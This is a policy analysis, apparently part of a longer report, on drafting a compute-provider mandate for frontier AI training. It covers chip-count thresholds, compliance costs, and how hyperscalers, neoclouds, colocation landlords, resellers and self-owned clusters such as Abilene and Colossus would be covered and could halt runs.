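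Each customer's use needs a separate running total. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and trigger warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. That would catch a job spread over several months at one provider. Catching a job split among several providers would require each provider to report its large accounts to the agency, which could match customer names across the reports.

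### What a low floor costs

The burden on small firms is easiest to judge as a share of revenue. Suppose an H100 earns $2 an hour around the clock, and building and maintaining the tools costs any operator at least $1 million a year. Both numbers are guesses, but the shares of revenue they imply are informative.

| Operator's H100s | Yearly revenue | Cost of compliance as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
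| 16 | $280,000 | about 360% |
| 760 | $13 million | 7.5% |
| 1,900 | $33 million | 3% |
| 50,500 | $885 million | 0.1% |

A floor at the treaty level would force small operators to close or sell to larger ones. Most would survive a floor at the export rule's level, though 7.5% of revenue could easily be a young company's entire profit. Shared contractors, like the "trusted third parties" that serve small telephone companies, would lower the cost somewhat.

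California protected small developers with a revenue test. A committee amended SB 53 to require $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly. The final law reserves its most demanding duties for developers with more than $500 million, according to the National Law Review, and affiliates' revenue counts toward the total, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Revenue would be a poor test for compute suppliers, because even a very large one has no revenue on the day it opens, but the two levels of duty are worth copying.

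The lower level could start at 12 million TPP, a measure some operators already have to calculate for the export rule. Companies above it would only have to register, report their capacity annually and name a contact. This would cost little, and the agency would learn who would be affected if it lowered the main floor. The same figure could also be the statutory minimum for the full duty.

The full duty to build the tools could start at about 30 million TPP, or 1,900 H100s. That figure comes from taking half of 10^26 as the reference run, because most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26, and then asking for a quarter of it within 90 days in 8-bit arithmetic, the faster option for a developer in a hurry. Someone who trusted the larger public estimates of frontier runs could reasonably double it. The size clause might then read:

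> A person has threshold capacity if the accelerators that it and companies under common control administer, at all sites, have a combined total processing performance of 30 million or more. This total is the highest for any day in the past 12 months or the capacity due to enter service within six months, whichever is greater. The agency shall review the 30 million threshold every year and may change it, but not to less than 12 million.

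A developer that avoided covered operators would need nine suppliers, each just under this threshold, to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days using 8-bit arithmetic, or 18 using 16-bit. If training methods became six times as efficient within a year, two such suppliers could train an equally capable model in 8-bit arithmetic, so the agency could not safely skip even the first review.

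## Hyperscalers and GPU neoclouds

The biggest clouds far exceed the proposed floor of 1,900 H100s. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave held about 450 times that number, and Google held about six times as many as CoreWeave. Whether the draft definition covers them depends on two phrases. "Supplies time" has to include chips that a hyperscaler gives to its own researchers, and "administrative control" has to still apply when a neocloud hands a whole cluster to one tenant for years.

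### Compute that a hyperscaler supplies to itself

Google rents accelerators to start-ups under contract and bills them. Its managers decide how many accelerators to allocate to its own research lab, Google DeepMind, and any payment from the lab is a transfer between budgets. The start-ups and the lab may use the same chips, since a cloud company can move machines between outside customers and internal teams as demand changes.

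CALEA's "for hire" and SB 1047's "customer" would cover only the start-up's chips. Commerce's 2024 proposal had a further gap because, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), it defined a "training run" as a person's transaction with a compute provider. DeepMind could have trained a model for months without a transaction, and so arguably without a "training run". Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind was using enough compute at the end of 2025 for 79 clusters of 20,000 H100s.

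The word "customer" would also make coverage depend on the company's structure. A lab set up as a subsidiary with a written service agreement might count as a customer of its parent, but the same lab run as a department would not. A hyperscaler could therefore take its largest training runs outside the law by turning its lab from a subsidiary into a department.

The draft definition avoids this by stating that supply includes supply within the same company. Internal supply has no customer, so the duty to identify one should instead require the hyperscaler to record which team received the accelerators and which executive approved the allocation. Covering both internal and rented use is also simpler to build. If the law covered only rented machines, a hyperscaler would have to install or remove the tools whenever a machine moved between the two uses, or keep two separate fleets.

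### How neoclouds sell, and how much they can see

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes two ways to buy computing capacity. Most customers commit to a fixed amount for several years on "take-or-pay" terms, so they pay whether or not they use it. These contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025. Customers can also rent machines on demand and pay as they go.

Take-or-pay contracts weaken one of the main arguments for regulating through the cloud, that billing records already show how much computation a customer has used. Billing records do show this for on-demand rentals, but a customer that has reserved 20,000 H100s for five years pays the same whether the chips are training a model, answering questions or idle. The bill shows only that the customer had enough capacity for about 25 runs of 10^26 operations. The operator needs readings from the machines to measure actual use.

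Those readings depend partly on how the neocloud rents out its machines. Many clouds use a hypervisor, software that divides a machine among customers and lets the operator pause each one's share. A bare-metal machine has no hypervisor, so the customer's software runs directly on the hardware. CoreWeave runs its main service for managing large clusters this way to get more speed, and uses separate processors to keep customers' networks apart. An operator that controls those processors should be able to disconnect one customer's machines without logging in to them or affecting other customers.

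The table shows roughly what an operator can do under each arrangement, although contracts vary.

| Arrangement | What the operator can see | Smallest thing it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines on demand | Chip-hours for each account | One customer's virtual machine |
| Bare-metal machines | Chip-hours, hardware health, power and network use | One machine |
| Whole cluster for one tenant | The same, but often not which job a machine is running | One machine |
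| Managed training service | Each job and the machines it uses | One job |

The whole-cluster arrangement is the difficult case for a mandate. Suppose a tenant trains a model on half of its cluster and runs a public chatbot on the other half, using its own scheduling software to assign the work. The neocloud could cut off any machine but might not know which ones were training the model, so only the tenant could reliably halt the training and leave the chatbot running.

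Neoclouds can still monitor their clusters. CoreWeave sells software that tracks chips, networks and storage in real time, keeps audit logs, and can send faults to the company's own engineers. It also offers a version of Slurm, a common program for scheduling jobs on large clusters. An operator that provides the scheduler as well as the machines should be able to identify individual jobs, so its tools could be more precise.

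A cloud operator can count chip-hours, identify the account and disconnect the machines without reading the customer's data, so encryption doesn't prevent any of these tasks. Lu explains that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys. They also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the cloud company even while the chips are processing it. Amazon's engineers maintain its version through a restricted set of commands, none of which can reach customer data.

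Commerce's 2024 proposal came close to requiring operators to judge what a model is capable of. Operators could not do this, so the duty would have to rest on the developer. Lu also argues that the government can probably demand routine usage figures, but that forcing a cloud company to write decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment. A coverage clause that binds operators is therefore easier to defend if the statute says they never have to decrypt anything.

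### Who would be bound at Abilene

The wording of the definition determines whether a mandate covers sites as large as the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus's eight buildings held about 1.02 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, when the last two had just come into operation. Working together at 40% of their rated speed, the chips could perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about 34 hours.

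Crusoe built the campus with outside investors' money, through a $15 billion joint venture with Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl (Crusoe, 2025). A 2024 joint announcement on Business Wire described the first two buildings as "designed, built, and operated by Crusoe" and leased in full to one large cloud company. Data Center Dynamics noted earlier reports that the tenant was Oracle.

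Oracle owns the chips and also appears to be the operator in the sense that matters for a compute mandate. Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, and the research firm Sacra says Oracle leases the site, operates it and rents the compute to OpenAI. However, Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the buildings had been "delivered to the customer". Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use. It might also mean that OpenAI now decides which machines run which jobs, as a tenant of a whole cluster often does.

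Microsoft took over a planned extension next door after OpenAI decided against it. Crusoe is adding two buildings there, for a total of ten (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). Microsoft will own the chips and probably use them itself, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. The table compares the two projects.

| Wording of the definition | Eight buildings used by OpenAI | Two buildings for Microsoft |
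|---|---|---|
| Owns a data center | Crusoe and its investors | Crusoe or Microsoft, depending on who holds title |
| Operates a data center | Crusoe or Oracle | Crusoe or Microsoft |
| Owns accelerators | Oracle | Microsoft |
| Offers computing to customers | Oracle | Nobody, if Microsoft keeps the chips for its own use |
| Trains a frontier model | OpenAI | Microsoft, if it trains one there |
| Has administrative control of accelerators | Oracle, and OpenAI if it assigns machines to jobs | Microsoft |

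"Operates a data center" is the worst of these because it can refer to the building or to the computers. CoreWeave uses both senses in one filing. It reports that it "operated 43 data centers" at the end of 2025, then warns investors that it does not control the operation of the facilities it leases. Both statements can be true, since CoreWeave runs the machines and its landlords run the buildings. A statute should apply the word "operates" to the accelerators.

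Defining the provider as the owner of the accelerators clearly identifies who would be covered at both the OpenAI and Microsoft sites in Abilene. But a company can sell its chips to an investment fund and lease them back, and the fund would have no engineers to carry out an order. If the definition instead covered only a company that "offers computing to customers", Microsoft could train a frontier model for itself a short walk from OpenAI's machines, in buildings by the same developer, and the mandate would not bind any compute supplier there.

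Roles also change from site to site. SiliconANGLE (2024) notes that Crusoe rents out GPUs through its own cloud business, so it is a landlord at Abilene and a neocloud elsewhere. OpenAI itself leased a campus in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), whereas Oracle holds the lease at Abilene. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), Oracle has arranged leases for another 4.5 gigawatts to meet its commitments to OpenAI. A list of covered companies, or of types of company, would be hard to keep current. The duty should fall on whoever controls the machines, and any company that takes over a cluster above the floor should have to notify the agency first.

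### When one cloud rents from another

Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest customer, provided 62% of the company's revenue in 2024 (Fortune, 2025) and 67%, or about $3.4 billion, in 2025. CoreWeave names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as its main competitors among general-purpose clouds and says several of them are also customers.

Suppose Microsoft rents 20,000 H100s from CoreWeave and sublets them to an AI developer. Microsoft knows who the developer is, but CoreWeave knows only that the machines are on Microsoft's account. If the mandate covered only CoreWeave, CoreWeave couldn't tell which machines an order naming the developer applied to, and it might have to disconnect everything Microsoft rents from it.

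Binding Microsoft alone would work better at first, because Microsoft can match the developer to particular machines. But once Microsoft's lease ended, CoreWeave could rent the same cluster directly to a developer without having built any tools. Such direct sales are already large. In 2025, OpenAI placed an order with CoreWeave worth up to $6.5 billion and Meta placed one worth up to $14.2 billion, both running into 2031.

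The mandate should therefore bind both companies, each for what it controls. CoreWeave would need to be able to meter and disconnect machines, while Microsoft would need to know which customer was using them and be able to halt that customer's job. An order would normally go to Microsoft, and to CoreWeave if Microsoft failed to act. CoreWeave's obligation needs to be legally binding because a company that earns two thirds of its revenue from one customer is unlikely to cut that customer off voluntarily.

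Two sets of controls increase the risk of intrusion because they give intruders two targets. CALEA requires a carrier's employee to take deliberate action before a wiretap begins, and the risk would be lower if the statute applied that requirement to both companies. With a shared account reference, as with resellers, Microsoft would not have to give its customers' names to a competitor.

Binding both affects how the agency measures size. Listing each accelerator under one operator works for national totals, but it can fail when the agency decides who is covered. For example, a cloud company might own no chips and rent 1,500 H100s from each of ten neoclouds. If the chips counted only toward the neoclouds, all ten would be below the floor of 1,900, and the cloud company would be counted as having none. Yet it would control 15,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 97 days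 if spreading the work over ten sites did not slow it down. When deciding coverage, the agency should count a chip toward every company that has administrative control of it.

### Competition between large and small clouds

Hyperscalers could fairly object to a rule that exempted neoclouds. Some developers would move to a neocloud to avoid oversight, and some law-abiding customers would also move because they feared leaks or accidental shutdowns.

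Neoclouds can also be large. CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). The company says nine of the ten leading model providers are its customers.

The case for going easier on neoclouds rests on how they pay for their machines. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta build data centers with cash from their businesses, while neoclouds depend on outside funding, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) describes in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. CoreWeave's interest bill for the third quarter was $846 million. A new requirement that delays the opening of a cluster hurts a company with debts like these more than it hurts a hyperscaler, because the company owes interest before the cluster earns anything.

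The direct cost would hardly matter to CoreWeave. If the tools cost $1 million a year, the guess used earlier for the smallest operators, CoreWeave pays that much in interest in less than three hours. Even $10 million would be only about a day's interest. For a neocloud with 20,000 H100s, $1 million would be about 0.3% of annual revenue, a tenth of the share for a neocloud just above the floor. CoreWeave told investors that regulatory compliance had not been a material cost so far, but that new AI rules might require material investment.

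If the burden pushed smaller neoclouds to sell themselves to hyperscalers, it would concentrate a market that already worries regulators. Heim and colleagues cite inquiries by the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK Competition and Markets Authority into ties between large clouds and AI developers.

Uniform duties above a low floor are still the better choice. A neocloud with fewer than 1,900 H100s cannot take a whole frontier run from a hyperscaler, so exempting it would shift little frontier training. The companies that need help complying are those just above the floor, and shared contractors or grants would help them without leaving a gap in coverage. Everyone above the floor should also have the same deadline, as under CALEA, so that developers have no reason to seek out companies that comply later.

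Congress could also remove a financial risk that falls mainly on neoclouds. Their lenders rely on take-or-pay contracts and will want to know whether a tenant must keep paying while an order halts its job. The statute should provide that obeying an order does not breach the operator's contract and that the tenant's payments continue. This could help a heavily indebted company more than extending the deadline by a few months.

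### Wording that covers both

The draft definition can cover hyperscalers and neoclouds without naming either, provided that the statute explains what administrative control means:

> A person has administrative control of an accelerator if the person can assign it to users and withdraw it from them, whether or not the person owns it, charges for it or offers it to the public. A promise not to use that ability does not end the person's control. More than one person may have administrative control of the same accelerator, which then counts toward the capacity of each. "Users" includes the person's own staff and companies under common control. A person that rents accelerators for less than 90 days does not have administrative control merely because it assigns them to its own staff.

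The sentence about promises is meant to stop a neocloud from signing away its right to interrupt a tenant and then claiming that it no longer controls the machines. The 90-day exception exempts a university that rents a large cluster for a week. A developer could use the same exception by keeping its leases just under 90 days, but the mandate would still bind the neocloud, which could still disconnect the machines.

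At Abilene, this wording could require Oracle to meter and disconnect machines. It could also require OpenAI to halt individual jobs, if OpenAI itself assigns the machines to those jobs.

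## Colocation facilities, resellers and brokers

The draft definition covers a company that can both assign machines to users and withdraw them. Many companies in the supply chain can do only part of this. A colocation landlord can switch off a tenant's electricity but cannot assign a chip to anyone. A reseller that only handles sales may know who is using a cluster but be unable to stop them. The definition covers neither, so a developer might try to use one or both to evade the mandate.

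### What a landlord can know and do

A colocation landlord knows who signed the lease and who enters the building. It also knows how much power each tenant draws, usually because it bills them for it. It often installs the cables that link tenants' rooms to each other and to outside networks. It can lock a tenant out, unplug those cables or cut the power.

A colocation landlord cannot see individual jobs. Suppose a neocloud leases a hall that draws 6 megawatts, enough for about 4,000 H100s, and rents the chips to 40 customers. The landlord has one tenant and one power reading. If one of the 40 customers is training a dangerous model, the landlord can stop it only by shutting down the other 39 too. Disconnecting the hall from the outside network would also affect every customer, and a job already running might continue.

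The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule on infrastructure as a service (IaaS) probably did not cover colocation providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security described IaaS as letting customers use servers without taking on the direct cost of maintaining and operating them, whereas colocation tenants bring their own servers and pay to run them. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, expected the rule to cover "certain data center operators", which could include some colocation providers.

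Commenters seem to have said little about colocation. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's membership includes data centers, but its filing is mostly about web services and resellers. The coalition presumed that a "direct provider" was a company that owns and operates both the facilities and the computing equipment. On that reading, a landlord that owns only the building would have no duties.

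### Three rules for landlords

The simplest rule is to exempt landlords. A tenant that runs a large cluster in a rented hall is an operator, so the mandate already binds it, just as it would in its own building. This works as long as the tenant registers, since otherwise the agency may never learn that the cluster exists.

A lighter duty would help with that. A landlord could report the name and peak power draw of any tenant that uses more than 1 megawatt across the landlord's sites. The 1,900 H100s at the proposed floor draw roughly 2.8 megawatts, at about 1.5 kilowatts each. About 830 B200s would provide the same computing capacity and draw 1.7 megawatts, at the 2 kilowatts each assumed earlier. A 1-megawatt threshold would cover both, though the agency would have to lower it as chips became more efficient.

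The landlord would mostly be copying figures from its invoices. Many of the tenants it reported would be doing something other than AI, but it wouldn't have to work out which. The agency could compare the reports with its register of operators and ask any tenant not on the register how many accelerators it had.

The third rule would bind the landlord fully whenever no covered operator runs the machines. Suppose five companies, unrelated on paper, each rent a room and install 1,200 H100s, and then ask the landlord to run fast cables between the rooms. No company reaches the floor of 1,900, but together they have 6,000. Someone should be able to stop that cluster, and the landlord is the only other company on the site.

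Full duties would still be a mistake, because the landlord would need administrative access to its tenants' machines to meter and halt individual jobs. Tenants would resist with good reason, since an intruder in the landlord's systems could then reach every company in the building. It would be better to require what a landlord can do, which is to cut power to one tenant without affecting the others and to report fast links between tenants whose combined draw exceeds 1 megawatt. Large training runs save their progress regularly, so a developer whose power was cut would lose only hours of work. The saved model would remain intact, and the developer could try to continue elsewhere.

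Landlords should have the lighter duty in every case, with the power to disconnect a tenant as a last resort. A landlord that also rents out its own accelerators would count as an operator only for those machines.

### How a large cluster can look like many small accounts

Resellers create the opposite problem, because the operator can see and disconnect the machines but may not know who is using them. The hypothetical chain below has four levels, with every machine in the same data center.

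| Level | What it holds | Largest customer it sees |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 10,000 H100s, of which 6,000 go to wholesalers | A wholesaler with 1,500 |
| Four wholesalers | 1,500 each | A marketplace with 375 |
| Four marketplaces | 1,500 each, from all four wholesalers | An account with 750 |
| One developer | 6,000, through eight accounts in affiliates' names | None |

In the last column, only the wholesalers reach the floor of 1,900 H100s, or even the 760 at which companies would have to register. Yet the developer has more than three times the floor. At 40% of their rated speed, its chips could perform about 3.7 × 10^25 8-bit operations in 90 days, over a third of a 10^26 run. If the developer rented them for 90 days or more, it would itself be a covered provider, but a developer that went to this much trouble would be unlikely to register.

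Clouds normally keep different customers' networks apart, so the developer would need the operator's help to join all 6,000 chips into one fast cluster. The operator should ask questions if it gets a request to connect machines held by four supposedly separate wholesalers. When measuring a customer's size, the statute should treat all machines on one fast network as belonging to one customer, however many accounts they are under. The statute would still need to consider customers' names, because the developer could avoid making the request by leaving the groups separate and using them for work that needs less communication, such as generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

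### Duties passed down by contract

A mandate can get the names by making the operator impose the duty on its customers, who impose it on theirs. The 2024 proposal took this approach with foreign resellers. It would have required an American provider to hand over a copy of a foreign reseller's identification program within ten days of a request from Commerce. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, the provider would also have had to drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew, or should have known, that the reseller had not fixed problems the provider had identified.

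The direct cost of teaching foreign resellers the rules is low. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that each provider would spend 120 hours of a manager's time and 10 hours of a lawyer's, or $15,730 in total. It could not estimate the number of these resellers because providers treat that information as confidential.

In the example, though, the operator has no contract with the marketplaces. If it received an order naming the developer, it would have to ask four wholesalers, each of which would have to ask four marketplaces. Each marketplace knows two account names and nothing about the other six, so nobody adds up the eight accounts. A 30-day deadline for dropping an uncooperative reseller is also too long, because the developer's chips could perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations in that time, slightly more than a cluster at the floor could perform in 90 days.

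Contracts also work only if the companies that sign them are willing to enforce their terms. An operator that sells most of its capacity through wholesalers has a strong reason not to look for violations. Contract terms are still useful where a statute cannot easily bind the reseller directly, such as when the reseller is a foreign company.

### Direct duties on resellers

The statute could instead bind resellers directly. There is a telephone precedent for this, in which the FCC covered internet calling companies even though they owned no lines, because their own servers directed the calls. A marketplace whose software assigns machines to buyers and can take them back is in much the same position. It has administrative control of those machines, and would be a covered provider if there were enough of them.

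In the example, each marketplace has 1,500 H100s, so at a floor of 1,900 it would have to register but not identify its customers. The duty to identify customers therefore needs to start at fewer H100s than the duty to build tools. If it started at the registration level of 760, it would apply to all eight resellers.

The account size that resellers must report also matters. If they reported only accounts above 760 H100s, all eight of the developer's accounts would fall just below the threshold. A threshold of 100 H100s would catch them but still exclude hobbyists and most university groups, because renting 100 H100s costs about $1.75 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. To stay below that threshold, the developer would have to split its 6,000 chips across more than 60 accounts.

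The agency could match the accounts if each reseller recorded the customer's beneficial owners and source of payment, as the 2024 proposal would have required for foreign customers. The records would then show that eight affiliates of one developer had a common owner, but they might not link unrelated front companies. Direct duties would therefore do little against a developer that could find such companies.

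The cost could be heavy for a small reseller. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, one of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. A reseller of 1,500 H100s might take in $26 million a year, but if it kept a tenth of that after paying its supplier, $1 million would be almost 40% of what it kept. The estimate, however, assumes that the company must rebuild an automated sign-up system to check every customer. A reseller that had to check only accounts above 100 H100s would have at most about 15 such accounts at a time and could check them by hand.

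### When no reseller has the duty

Some resellers will be too small to bind, and others will ignore the law. A third rule therefore makes the operator responsible for identifying any user that no registered reseller has agreed to identify. The FCC took a similar approach, with a similar loss of precision, when it exempted cafes that offer Wi-Fi but covered the companies that supply their connections.

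If the developer had only 300 of one wholesaler's 1,500 chips and the operator could not tell which, an order to stop the developer's work could take the other 1,200 chips away from other customers. This would be unfair to them, but the risk would give resellers a commercial reason to keep good records and customers a reason to choose resellers that did.

| Rule | Who must know the developer | What an order naming the developer leads to in the example |
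|---|---|---|
| Duties passed down by contract | The marketplaces, under their contracts | Questions pass through two levels, and nobody totals the accounts |
| Direct duties above 1,900 H100s | No reseller | The operator cannot tell which machines to stop |
| Direct duties above 760 H100s | All four marketplaces | The agency matches the accounts and the operator disconnects them |
| Operator answers for gaps | A registered reseller or, failing that, the operator | The operator disconnects the right machines or the reseller's whole block |

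A mandate should combine the last two rules. Resellers above the registration level would identify their customers directly, and operators would answer for the rest, using contracts where they chose to. The clause might read:

> For each accelerator it supplies through another company, a covered provider shall record either the user or a registered reseller that has agreed in writing to identify the user. If no registered reseller has agreed, the covered provider shall identify the user itself or withdraw the accelerator. A registered reseller shall give its supplier a reference for each account and, on lawful demand, tell the agency who is using it.

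This clause assumes a covered provider at the top of the chain, but there may not be one. A wholesaler could buy time on 600 H100s from each of ten small operators and sell time on all 6,000 to one developer. The wholesaler would be a covered provider if its own software assigned the machines, but if it just passed on login details, only the developer would be covered. The statute should therefore forbid a reseller from selling more than 1,900 H100s' worth of time from uncovered operators unless the reseller can meter and disconnect the machines. The wholesaler could get that ability by contract, perhaps by paying the small operators to install a shared tool.

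The definition of "reseller" should depend on whether a company passes accelerator time on to someone else, with or without its supplier's consent. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted the term to cover only companies that buy computing for resale with the supplier's express authorization. That would reasonably exclude a company that builds an ordinary application on rented servers, but it would also exclude anyone who resells capacity without permission. A developer looking for a discreet supplier would want that kind of reseller.

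### Brokers and managed-service firms

A broker that introduces a buyer to an operator, takes a commission and leaves the two to sign a contract needs hardly any regulation, because the operator learns who the customer is when it opens the account. The 2024 proposal would have excluded such brokers. Its text, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a reseller as someone who holds an account for supplying computing to others, and these brokers have no such account.

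If a business that calls itself a broker signs both contracts, collects the payments and keeps each side's name from the other, the operator knows no more than if it had sold to a reseller, and the law should treat the business as one. Online marketplaces run by a company should also be classified by what they do. One that only lists offers is a broker, one that sells in its own name is a reseller, and one whose software also assigns the machines has administrative control of them. An inspector could tell them apart by buying an hour of computing and checking whose name is on the invoice and who issued the login.

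Managed-service firms run machines that belong to others. If a bank buys 2,500 H100s and hires a firm to create accounts, schedule jobs and remove users, the firm is an operator, although it owns no chips and doesn't sell computing in the usual sense. The bank is also an operator if it keeps the power to do these things itself. A contractor that only replaces broken parts on the bank's instructions doesn't have that power.

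Adding up a managed-service firm's machines can put it over the floor even if it has no right to use them together. A firm that runs 200 H100s for each of 20 hospitals, for example, administers 4,000, twice the floor. It would be a good candidate for an individual exemption, provided each hospital's machines stayed on a separate network. A general exemption for managed services would be much riskier. BSA, a software trade group, asked Commerce to clearly exclude platform services from the 2024 proposal. If a compute mandate had that exclusion, a reseller could escape it by adding job-scheduling software to its rented machines and calling the result a platform.

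### The objection that they cannot see the work

Colocation landlords and resellers could object that the law would make them police workloads they cannot see. Cloud companies raised this objection in 2024. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter*, from a group of trade associations, argued that providers do not readily have the information that the proposed reports on AI training would require. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition went further, writing that providers have no way to monitor customers' workloads and lack the staff to judge whether a program meets a technical definition of dangerous AI.

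The coalition is clearly right on the second point, and a landlord or reseller is in an even worse position to judge. On the first point, its own filing suggests that providers can see quite a lot. The coalition cites evidence that providers use automated tools to compare an account's activity with its past behavior. It also argues that rented computing is less risky than a criminal's own computer because the provider controls the resources and can build systems to detect abuse.

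The duties proposed here require only facts that a company already has or can get from its direct customer. A landlord would report names and megawatts, and a reseller names and accelerator counts. Neither would have to decide whether a customer was training a model or whether that model was dangerous.

Resellers would also need protection when a customer lies. The coalition points to a federal rule that lets television distributors rely on certifications from the companies that supply their programs, unless the distributor knew or should have known that a certification was false. The same standard would suit resellers, but it should not protect a company that avoids finding out the truth. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a definition of knowledge that would prevent this because it includes the willful avoidance of facts. Under that definition, a marketplace that rented 750 H100s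 to each of two new companies with the same payment account could not claim it did not know.

Routine reports still face a legal obstacle. CCIA noted that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, bars remote computing providers from disclosing customer records without legal process, and asked the government to clarify how the proposed rule would interact with that law. A compute mandate would have the same problem, because the agency can match accounts across resellers only if it receives customers' names before it suspects anyone. Congress would have to authorize those reports expressly and should limit them to the customer's identity, ownership, source of payment and number of accelerators.

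## Clusters that AI developers own themselves

A developer that trains on its own machines has no outside compute supplier, unlike one that rents a cluster, whether directly or through resellers. Under a law copied from CALEA, a developer that owns its cluster could argue that it sells nothing "for hire", has no subscribers and runs a private network, which CALEA exempts.

The private-network exclusion did limited harm to wiretapping. A suspect on an office switchboard usually wanted to call someone outside the office, and that call crossed the lines of a carrier that could tap it. A training run can begin and end inside one company's buildings, so under the same exclusion no covered company would handle it. That exclusion could be the largest gap in a compute mandate modeled on CALEA.

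The draft definition formally closes the gap by counting compute supplied within the same company. But it leaves the developer in charge of the tools for measuring and stopping its own training.

### Which developers run their own machines

Until SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The other leading developers that own chips belong to larger companies that also use the chips for advertising and other products. Epoch AI reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and used 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. The smaller of those numbers is about eight times the proposed floor of 1,900.

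SpaceX's two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million of them after the rental to Anthropic. That is enough to perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about 32 hours at 40% of their rated speed. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) counted another 3.6 gigawatts under construction in November and put the company's target for 2027 at about 13 gigawatts.

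A law covering only rented compute might not cover Colossus 1 for long. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out the site after slow connections and mismatched chips made the site hard to link to others. But either side can cancel the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and SpaceX could then use the machines for its own models.

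The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of what each developer or its parent company owns.

| Developer | H100-equivalents owned | Direction in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 million (end of 2025) | Google also rents 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 million (end of 2025) | Adding rented cloud capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 1.4 million (mid-2026) | SpaceX is building quickly and renting capacity out |
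| Anthropic | Very few | Leasing dedicated data centers |
| OpenAI | Very few | Leasing a 10-gigawatt campus |

Anthropic and OpenAI are moving toward running clusters that they don't own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the compute for $125.2 billion over five years. Separately, Macquarie (2026) announced in August that GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management will co-own Theseus Infrastructure, which will "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors describes a third arrangement, in which a financing vehicle bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic.

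Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). An ownership test would miss nearly all of this.

OpenAI's Ohio campus is similar. Deutscher reports that SB Energy will own and operate the site, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028. But OpenAI will control the computing hardware, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI рассматривает аренду кампуса ЦОД в Огайо мощностью 10 ГВт* (2026). For oversight, the deal brings OpenAI closer to Meta's position, because OpenAI would not be using the machines through a cloud company, although Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, calls it a pivot from building compute to renting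 it.

### When the developer holds the switch

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. These checks work because the airline and the passenger are different parties. If the mandate simply added owners to its list of covered companies, a developer that owns its cluster would be checking itself.

The mandate would achieve much less for these clusters. Identifying the customer would be trivial. The developer could already halt its own job, so requiring that ability by law would add little. Usage records would still be valuable, but the company keeping them would have a reason to alter them. Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies' self-reports may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing.

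If an agency ordered a developer to stop a training run that had already cost $100 million, the employees responsible for stopping it would work for the company that had spent the money. They could wait for lawyers, claim that the machines were only answering customers' questions, or copy the partly trained model to another site first. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. Those commitments were voluntary, and a legal duty with penalties would be harder to ignore, but the record is a poor reason to rely on developers' self-restraint.

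Cloud companies aren't neutral either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, compete with it and buy its products, as Forlini notes. Any of them might hesitate to stop a run that supported its investment, or be too eager to stop a rival's. But an outside operator would at least keep a second set of records and face its own penalties for ignoring an order. Anthropic has commercial reasons to rely less on cloud companies. It warns in its share prospectus that suppliers could learn about its business and put their own computing needs first. Anthropic Direct is meant to reduce that reliance, but it could also remove the outsider best placed to stop a run.

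### Who else could hold it

The mandate must still start by binding operators whether or not they sell anything. This gives inspectors records to examine and makes a named executive liable for false records.

Congress could restore some independence by requiring an outside monitor at the largest self-run clusters. The monitor would receive a live copy of the usage readings and be able to disconnect the accelerators from one another, which would stop a training run. The monitor would not need to see the model or its training data.

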